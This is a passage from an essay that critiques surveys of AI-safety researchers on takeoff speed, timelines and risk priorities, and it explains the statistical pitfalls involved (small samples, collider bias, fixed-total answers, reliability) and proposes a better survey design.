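Suppose two people both expect AI to match humans at desk work in 2030. The first expects a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly designs good robots, and answers 2031. The second expects slow progress after 2030 and answers 2036. They are in different groups because they disagree about takeoff speed, so for people like them the survey's AGI date measures takeoff speed fairly well. Other respondents' dates may depend entirely on when they expect human-level software, and there is no way to tell the two kinds of respondent apart.

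Asking for a second date would have solved most of this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports expectations for both AGI-like systems and superintelligence. Most of the 111 expected the first within a few years and the second soon after it. Over half also thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they considered acceptable. With two dates from each person, an analyst can compare the gap between them with that person's view of the risk. But the respondents were national security professionals, so their answers couldn't stand in for those of people in the safety field.

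In the discussion of the summit results, a reader asked one commenter for his median time from "weak AGI" to superintelligence, using a forecasting website's definitions. The commenter declined because he worried that the answer would depend on finicky details, but he put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%.

### When timelines can stand in for takeoff speed

There are good reasons to expect the two beliefs to be somewhat connected. The clearest is that AI can help with AI research before it reaches human level. Someone who thinks this help will be large should expect human-level AI sooner and rapid progress once AI does all the research.

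*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a model by Tom Davidson that includes this effect. The model measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all of them takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training it to do 20%. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware.

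The duration of takeoff then follows from how fast effective compute grows:

years of takeoff = log(10,000) / log(growth factor per year)

If it grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years. If AI's own research raises that to a hundredfold a year, takeoff lasts two. If takeoff starts in 2029, with AI that can do 20% of tasks, AGI would arrive in 2033 at the slower rate and 2031 at the faster one. Two respondents who disagreed only about this growth rate would be on opposite sides of the summit survey's dividing line.

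Timelines are a fair stand-in for takeoff speed here because this takeoff *ends* at AGI, so a faster one necessarily brings the AGI date forward. In Bostrom's account, takeoff starts at roughly human level, and its length doesn't affect when it starts. Beliefs about timelines and takeoff speed are then connected only if people think that progress before and after that point depends on the same things.

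The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separately forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. A fast takeoff in this model usually requires each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the one before. That depends largely on whether AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results, improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Someone could therefore be confident that coding will be automated by 2030 but have no idea whether takeoff will be fast. The simulations range from a takeoff of a few months, once AI can do all the research, to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power becomes available.

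Eli Lifland adjusted the model's forecasts by hand, giving longer timelines and a faster takeoff. He moved his median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that point from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. Kokotajlo, who worked on the same model, trusted it less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

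Using timelines as a proxy for takeoff speed would misclassify guests who expected a long wait and then a fast takeoff, or a short wait and then a slow one.

Beliefs about timelines would be a poor substitute for beliefs about takeoff speed even if the two were moderately correlated. Suppose that belief in short timelines correlates at 0.3 with belief in a fast takeoff, and belief in a fast takeoff correlates at 0.4 with wanting more effort on misaligned takeover. If timelines are linked to wanting more effort only through takeoff beliefs, the correlation between them will be only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

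But timelines probably matter in other ways. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may want more people on alignment now because there are only three years left to recruit them. Someone who expects it in 2040 may think the field will grow by itself, or that much of today's research will be out of date by then. None of these reasons depends on how fast AI improves after AGI arrives. They could explain the whole split at 2032 even if takeoff beliefs had no effect on anyone's priorities.

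### The next researcher and the biggest danger

The priorities question was about changes to current effort, so a respondent who answered "less" on misaligned takeover could still believe it is the greatest danger and want it to keep most of the field's people and money.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing careers, shows how these judgements can differ. It assesses the risk that AI will concentrate power in a few human hands by how large, neglected and solvable the problem seems. 80,000 Hours ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first on its list of problems, but it knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of power concentration. It finds the solvability of that problem hard to judge because so few people have tried anything. A respondent who agreed with all of this could answer "much more" on human takeover and "no change" on misaligned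 takeover.

The effect of neglect can be large. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people working on a risk cuts that risk by 5%. Suppose also that misaligned takeover has a 20% chance and 1,000 people working on it, while human takeover has a 5% chance and 40 people. Ten more people on human takeover are about a third of a doubling and lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. Ten more on misaligned takeover are about a seventieth of a doubling and lower it by about 0.014 points. The ten people do nearly six times as much good on human takeover, though it is only a quarter as likely.

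Some respondents said they had reasoned this way. One considered all the issues extremely important and answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected. Another wanted more effort on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand, which is a point about solvability. A third thought national-security agencies would deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the community should spend less on it. The same respondent wanted more attention to authoritarian states because they saw those agencies as a more likely source of that danger.

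The results therefore don't contradict the 2020 survey, in which the median respondent gave misalignment scenarios half of the conditional probability. Respondents in 2026 could have held the same view of which risks were likely and still wanted the next recruits to work on something else. Memos that attendees wrote for the summit suggest that opinion had also changed somewhat. Attendees broadly agreed that risks from *aligned* AI, such as entrenched authoritarian rule, could be as important as alignment itself. But the memos also described disagreement about how well alignment was going. Some attendees thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous if the models were more capable.

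That disagreement could explain the split at 2032 even if takeoff speed had no effect. If leaders who were optimistic about alignment also tended to have longer timelines, they would want less effort on misaligned takeover because they thought the problem was under control. The survey had no question about how hard alignment is, so its data can't test this explanation.

### Who was in the room

The results drew objections as soon as they appeared. One critic said the invitations strongly favoured people whose views matched those of a cluster he associated with effective altruism and two of its research hubs, Constellation and Trajan House. He guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also said prominent people in it had written widely read memos arguing for prioritising the risk of human takeover, and that the organisers had put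 these on the reading list. He thought that polling the guests afterwards and announcing that leaders agreed mostly amplified existing voices.

One of the organisers accepted part of this. Some talks and some of the most popular memos emphasised human takeover, and some people answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos arguing for more attention to aligned AI then did well, while some that the organisers had highlighted at the start did not. The organiser lacked complete data but thought many people had probably answered before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. Many would already have had opinions on the subject, since disagreements about how the field used its resources were part of the reason for the survey.

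The memos are a bigger problem for the average of +0.78 than for the split at 2032. If they raised everyone's support for human takeover by half a point, the average would be half a point too high, but the difference between people with early and late AGI dates would stay the same. They would distort the split only if they influenced one group more, or if people with late dates were more likely to have read them before answering.

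The narrow guest list matters more when looking for a link between beliefs. Another commenter named five groups outside the cluster that also say they care about existential risk: people around MIRI, the movement to pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study risks from many interacting AIs and from society's response, and people around Anthropic. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. If few people from MIRI's circle attended, the survey missed many of the people who best fit the common explanation, and any link in the whole field would look weaker among the guests. Academics who doubt both a fast takeoff and misaligned takeover would have been useful for the same reason.

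The first critic also objected to the words "on the current margin". He suspected that some respondents imagined the whole field growing and voted for more of nearly everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget. Under a fixed budget, more effort on human takeover means less on something else, and misaligned takeover is an obvious candidate. This could explain a slightly negative average. The organiser's reply addressed the guest list and the memos but not this point.

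The ambiguity could also have produced the split by timeline. People who expect AGI by 2030 may want the whole field to grow immediately, while those who expect it in 2040 may think more about how to divide a limited budget. The first group would then give misaligned takeover a higher score even if both groups wanted it to receive the same share of the field's money. Asking each respondent to divide 100 points among the risks would remove that difference.

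## What samples of this size can and cannot show

The summit survey found a correlation of −0.25 between expected AGI year and risk estimate among 59 people. A different 59 people would have produced a different correlation, and a short calculation shows roughly how different, for this survey and the others.

### How far off a correlation can be

Researchers usually express this kind of uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 samples. For correlations, the usual method comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. Correlations can't go beyond −1 or +1, so estimates near those limits scatter unevenly. Fisher stretched the scale to even out the scatter:

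*z* = ½ × ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the correlation and ln is the natural logarithm. On the stretched scale, an estimate from *n* people typically differs from the true value by about 1/√(*n* − 3), and 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 times that distance. For the summit, *z* is −0.255 and the typical error is 1/√56, or 0.134. The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.517 to +0.007, which is −0.48 to +0.01 on the ordinary scale.

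So the guests who expected AGI soon may have been much more worried than the others, or no more worried. The interval also treats the 59 as a random sample, which they weren't, so it understates the uncertainty about the whole field.

Estimating a correlation precisely takes a large sample. *An elaboration on sample size determination for correlations based on effect sizes* (Bujang, 2024) puts the required sample at 355 people for estimating a correlation of 0.2 to within 0.1, and at 1,417 for estimating it to within 0.05. A few extreme answers can also distort a correlation, and the summit's risk estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Correlating people's ranks instead of their raw answers reduces this problem, and by Bujang's figures it takes only 362 people instead of 355 for the same precision.

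### Links too small to find

Before running a survey, researchers can work out its statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect a link that really exists. "Detect" normally means that the result is statistically significant: if there were no link, a result at least this extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time. Hulley, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Designing Clinical Research*, give the usual formula for the number of people needed:

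*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / *C*)² + 3

*C* is the expected correlation after Fisher's z-transformation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. For a correlation of 0.2, *C* is 0.203 and the required sample is about 194 people. The formula can also be solved for the smallest correlation that a sample of a given size would usually detect.

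| Sample | People | Smallest correlation detected four times in five | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired study of sceptics and worried experts, 2023 | 22 | 0.57 | 14% |
| Summit survey, 2026 | 59 | 0.36 | 33% |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | 75 | 0.32 | 41% |
| AI Impacts 2023, estimated overlap for one explosion question | 145 | 0.23 | 68% |
| The same for all three explosion questions | 425 | 0.14 | 99% |

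A sample the size of the summit's would have a two-in-three chance of missing a real correlation of 0.2. Other fields have the same problem. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of 515 publications, found that half of the studies that collected new data had 80 participants or fewer, and that about 83% were too small to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably.

Comparing two groups is no easier. If an analyst splits 60 people into two groups of 30, the groups' averages have to differ by roughly 0.73 standard deviations for the analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average. If answers about misaligned takeover had a standard deviation of one point on the summit's five-point scale, the averages would have to differ by nearly three-quarters of a point.

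A non-significant result does not show that there is no link. Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that about half of scientific papers wrongly assume it does. Suppose a survey of 59 people found a correlation of 0.15 between expecting a fast takeoff and fearing misaligned AI. This result isn't significant, but it would be about as likely if the true correlation were 0.3 as if it were zero.

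To argue that a link is absent, researchers first have to decide what correlation would be too small to matter. They can then run what Halsey calls an equivalence test, which checks whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit in either direction. If the limit is 0.2, a sample of 59 can't pass, because even an observed correlation of zero would have an interval from −0.22 to +0.22. If there is no link, a study needs about 210 people to have an 80% chance of passing at that limit.

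Small samples also exaggerate the links they find. With 59 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, only samples that overestimate it will give a significant result, and the correlations in those samples will average about 0.33. A video published with *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* shows this effect in samples of 10 to 150 drawn from 10,000 cases with a true correlation of 0.3. The significant correlations in the smallest samples are far higher than that. The first survey to report a significant link between takeoff speed and risk priorities will therefore probably overstate it, unless the survey is much larger than most so far.

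### Answers that have to total 100%

Respondents to the 2020 survey divided a fixed total among six options, so negative correlations would appear even if they had answered at random. Clarke described the correlations between scenarios as weak, which seems to compare them with zero instead of with what random answers would produce.

An online post, *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?*, works out how negative they would be, using a stick broken into pieces. However the stick breaks, the pieces add up to the same length, so the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is zero. That variance also equals the sum of the pieces' own variances plus a term for each pair of pieces, counted twice. For six pieces with the same variance *σ*² and the same correlation *ρ* between every pair,

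0 = 6*σ*² + 30*ρσ*²

which gives *ρ* = −0.2. So if the six options varied equally and there was no real pattern, the correlations between them would average −0.2. A correlation of zero between war and misuse could then be a sign that the same people fear both. It would be a faint sign, though, because a single correlation from 75 people has a margin of error of about 0.23 either way.

The −0.2 is only a rough baseline, since the options did not vary equally. *A Bayesian method for detecting pairwise associations in compositional data* shows that shares of a total can have any correlation from −1 to +1 even when the underlying quantities are unrelated. Suppose respondents disagree only about "other scenarios" and always split the rest evenly among the five named ones. Someone who gives "other" 0% gives war and misuse 20% each, and someone who gives it 50% gives them 10% each. War and misuse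 would be perfectly correlated, although nobody saw any special connection between them.

A fixed total would also distort a comparison with takeoff speed. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, an analysis of a personality test with the same constraint, notes that the scores' covariances with any outside measure must add up to zero. (A covariance is a correlation before adjusting for how much each quantity varies.) If the six options vary equally, their correlations with takeoff beliefs must also add up to zero. If belief in a fast takeoff then correlates at +0.4 with "Superintelligence", whose description includes a fast takeoff, the other five correlations must average −0.08. War and misuse would seem to concern people who expect a slow takeoff slightly more, just because the percentages have to add up to a fixed total.

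Respondents skipped some scenarios under the one-hour rule, which makes the baseline harder to work out. A respondent who would give war, misuse and "Superintelligence" 20% each, and the remaining options 40%, might skip war. If she scales up the rest to fill the gap, her figure for misuse rises to 25%, though her opinion of misuse hasn't changed. Otherwise it stays at 20%. The baseline also depends on how many options people answer. For three equally variable options that add up to 100%, the baseline is −0.5.

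*Plant ionome diagnosis using sound balances*, a study of nutrients in mango trees, describes the same problem, in which statistical results change depending on what counts as the whole. Using ratios between answers avoids this, because the respondent who skips war rates misuse and "Superintelligence" as equally likely whether or not her missing answer is filled in. Another option is to simulate respondents who answer at random but skip as many scenarios as the real ones did, and see what correlations result. The raw data are private, so only the team that ran the 2020 survey could do either.

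### Who joins the field

A larger sample makes chance less of a problem, but it doesn't help if people's beliefs affect whether they are in the sample. Suppose that 30% of a group of 1,000 people expect a fast takeoff, 30% worry about misuse, and the two beliefs are unrelated.

| | Worries about misuse | Doesn't worry about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a fast takeoff | 90 | 210 |
| Doesn't expect a fast takeoff | 210 | 490 |

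If people join the AI safety field only when they hold at least one of these beliefs, the 490 with neither stay out and the other 510 join. Of those 510, only 90 of the 300 who expect a fast takeoff worry about misuse (30%), but all 210 of the others do. The correlation between the two beliefs is −0.7. A survey of the field would show that people who expect a fast takeoff are much less likely to worry about misuse, as the common explanation predicts, even though neither belief influences the other.

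A less strict rule can also produce a misleading correlation. If half the people with at least one belief join, and a tenth of those with neither, the correlation among members is still about −0.38. Surveying ten times as many members would only estimate this misleading figure more precisely.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a symptom-tracking app. Users who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19, but among users who had been tested for the virus, the drugs looked mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that different kinds of people ended up in each group.

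They also point out that the two beliefs being compared don't have to affect selection directly. People might enter AI safety either through Bostrom's book, which makes a fast takeoff seem plausible, or through a career in national security, which makes misuse seem urgent. Few people in the field would have come by both routes, so the two beliefs would seem to exclude each other even if employers never asked about either.

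In this imaginary field, the −0.7 means that a member's view on takeoff speed helps predict whether they worry about misuse, but it doesn't show that persuading members to expect a slower takeoff would make them worry more about misuse. To find out whether selection produced the pattern, researchers would also have to survey people outside the field, including some who considered joining and decided against it. Machine-learning authors are a useful comparison because few of them chose their careers based on either belief.

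Selection can also hide a link between takeoff beliefs and risk priorities. People who think AGI is very far away have little reason to work on existential risk from AI, and many people who worry about AI's present harms call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't go to a summit on existential security. Suppose the true correlation in a broad population is 0.4, but the people who attend an event vary only half as much in their takeoff beliefs. If nothing else about the relationship changes, the correlation among them falls to about 0.21. An 80% chance of detecting that correlation would require about 170 people, compared with 47 for a correlation of 0.4.

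### Answers people aren't sure of

Random variation in people's answers also weakens correlations. If someone says a takeoff will last a year on Monday and three years on Thursday, part of each answer is noise. Statisticians measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

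If both questions had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14, and detecting it would take about 400 people instead of 194. The number of people needed for a stable estimate increases by a similar factor. *The Factorial Validity of the Norwegian Version of the Multicomponent Training Distress Scale* cites a calculation that a stable estimate of a correlation of 0.2 takes 220 people if the measures are perfect and at least 490 if their reliability is 0.7.

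None of the surveys seems to report how reliable its takeoff or risk questions were, and there are reasons to doubt that reliability was high. In 2020 the median respondent's confidence was only 2 out of 6. Answers also depend heavily on how a question asks for a forecast. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that people who named the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a date 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for particular years implied a date 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar difference, with timelines 57% shorter when people named years. Combining both versions without adjusting for this would add a lot of variation unrelated to respondents' beliefs.

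Even careful researchers can misread what a question measured. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys, asked members what percentage of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been "rapid". Its organisers first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, then revised the wording after objections from readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two measures differ because someone who is sure that progress will be slow might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid.

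### Too many comparisons, and the wrong ones

Analysts who make many comparisons are likely to find some differences by chance. If people with short and long timelines had the same preferences about the summit survey's 14 sub-fields, and the 14 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be about 51%. Trying several cut-off years for "short" timelines would raise that chance further.

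It is also a mistake to conclude that two groups differ because a link is significant in one but not in the other. Suppose the correlation between takeoff speed and fear of misaligned AI is 0.40 among 40 technical researchers and 0.20 among 40 policy researchers. The first is significant and the second isn't, but this doesn't show that only technical researchers connect the two beliefs. A gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if the true correlations were equal. *Interaction effect*, a paper on this kind of error, explains that researchers need to test the difference itself. Reliably telling a true correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.2 would take about 325 people in each group.

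Group averages can also suggest a strong link between beliefs that are barely correlated among individuals. Suppose two organisations have 100 staff each. At one, 60 people expect a fast takeoff and 60 put misalignment first. At the other, 40 people hold each view. The averages for the two organisations are perfectly correlated, but if the two beliefs are unrelated within each organisation, the correlation across all 200 people is only 0.04. Comparisons between employers, or between safety researchers and machine-learning authors, can mislead in the same way.

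### When the job comes first

Even if a large, careful survey found a link, the common explanation might have cause and effect reversed. Researchers' choice of specialism could shape their beliefs about takeoff.

Suppose a graduate with no firm opinion about takeoff joins a team that drafts treaties on military AI. In their reports, her colleagues all assume a transition of about ten years, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and would be useless in a six-week takeoff. After three years, she assumes it too. A survey would record that she expects a slow takeoff and prioritises preventing war, but her views on takeoff came from her job.

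Adjusting for occupation wouldn't show whether people's beliefs or their occupation came first, so it would be better to survey people before they specialise, for example when they apply to training programmes, and again two years later. If those who went into treaty work had the same takeoff beliefs as other applicants when they applied, but expected slower takeoffs two years later, their work probably changed their minds. If they already differed when they applied, their beliefs may have influenced their choice of work, or an earlier experience may have influenced both.

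Surveys can also ask each person what they would expect under different assumptions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that LEAP did this in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. With rapid progress, the experts also gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, they expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same.

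These answers suggest that experts think faster progress would increase political dangers too. The same people answered both questions, so differences between respondents can't explain the rise from 2% to 10%. But the scenarios describe how far AI will get by 2030, which depends on timelines as well as takeoff speed. The answers also show only what people think would happen if progress were rapid, and they may still choose what to work on for unrelated reasons.

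### A better survey

A better survey would ask separately about things that earlier surveys combined or left out. One question could ask when AI will first be able to do all AI research without human help, and another could ask how long AI will then take to far surpass the best humans at every mental task. Respondents would also estimate the probability of each risk, without the probabilities having to add up to 100%, and say how they would divide 100 points of extra effort among the risks.

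The survey needs both of the last two questions. Dividing points shows which risk a person puts first, but because the total is fixed, it cannot show whether people who expect a fast takeoff worry more about every risk. The separate probabilities can show that. For the main test, the analyst could subtract each person's points for misuse from their points for misaligned takeover and correlate the difference with expected takeoff speed.

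The order of the questions should be random, because a person who has just predicted a two-month takeoff might feel that she ought to fear misaligned AI, and the question order would then help create the link between the two answers. All respondents should give their forecasts in the same format, either years or probabilities. The survey should also record their employer, type of work, time in the field, what they first read about AI risk, and how hard they think alignment is.

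The researchers should preregister their analysis, including the main comparison, any cut-off dates and how they will handle skipped questions. They can still change the plan later, as long as readers can see what they changed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered the analysis for their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, then switched to a different way of combining forecasts. They explained why and also reported the results of the method they had planned.

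Asking some people the same questions again after two weeks would show how reliable the answers are, since few would have had reason to change their views. Asking everyone again after a year would show whether a change in takeoff beliefs goes with a change in priorities. But it can be hard to get people to take part twice. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey and got 49 usable pairs of answers. This group's combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, even a 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant. At the same rate, getting 194 pairs would take about 1,400 people in the first round.

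LEAP has kept more of its members. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave about nine months apart, enough people to detect a correlation of about 0.17. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the panel's answers to questions about AI's effect on AI research. The institute could therefore compare members' expectations about speed with their later forecasts of risk, though many members don't work on AI safety.

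A survey of safety researchers needs at least 194 replies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. It needs about 260 if it has three main comparisons and uses a stricter threshold to account for them, or about 400 if it has only one comparison but both questions have a reliability of 0.7. In 2020, 56% of those invited replied. At that rate, getting 400 replies would take about 700 invitations, three times as many as Rethink Priorities sent for its 2022 survey of AI governance specialists.
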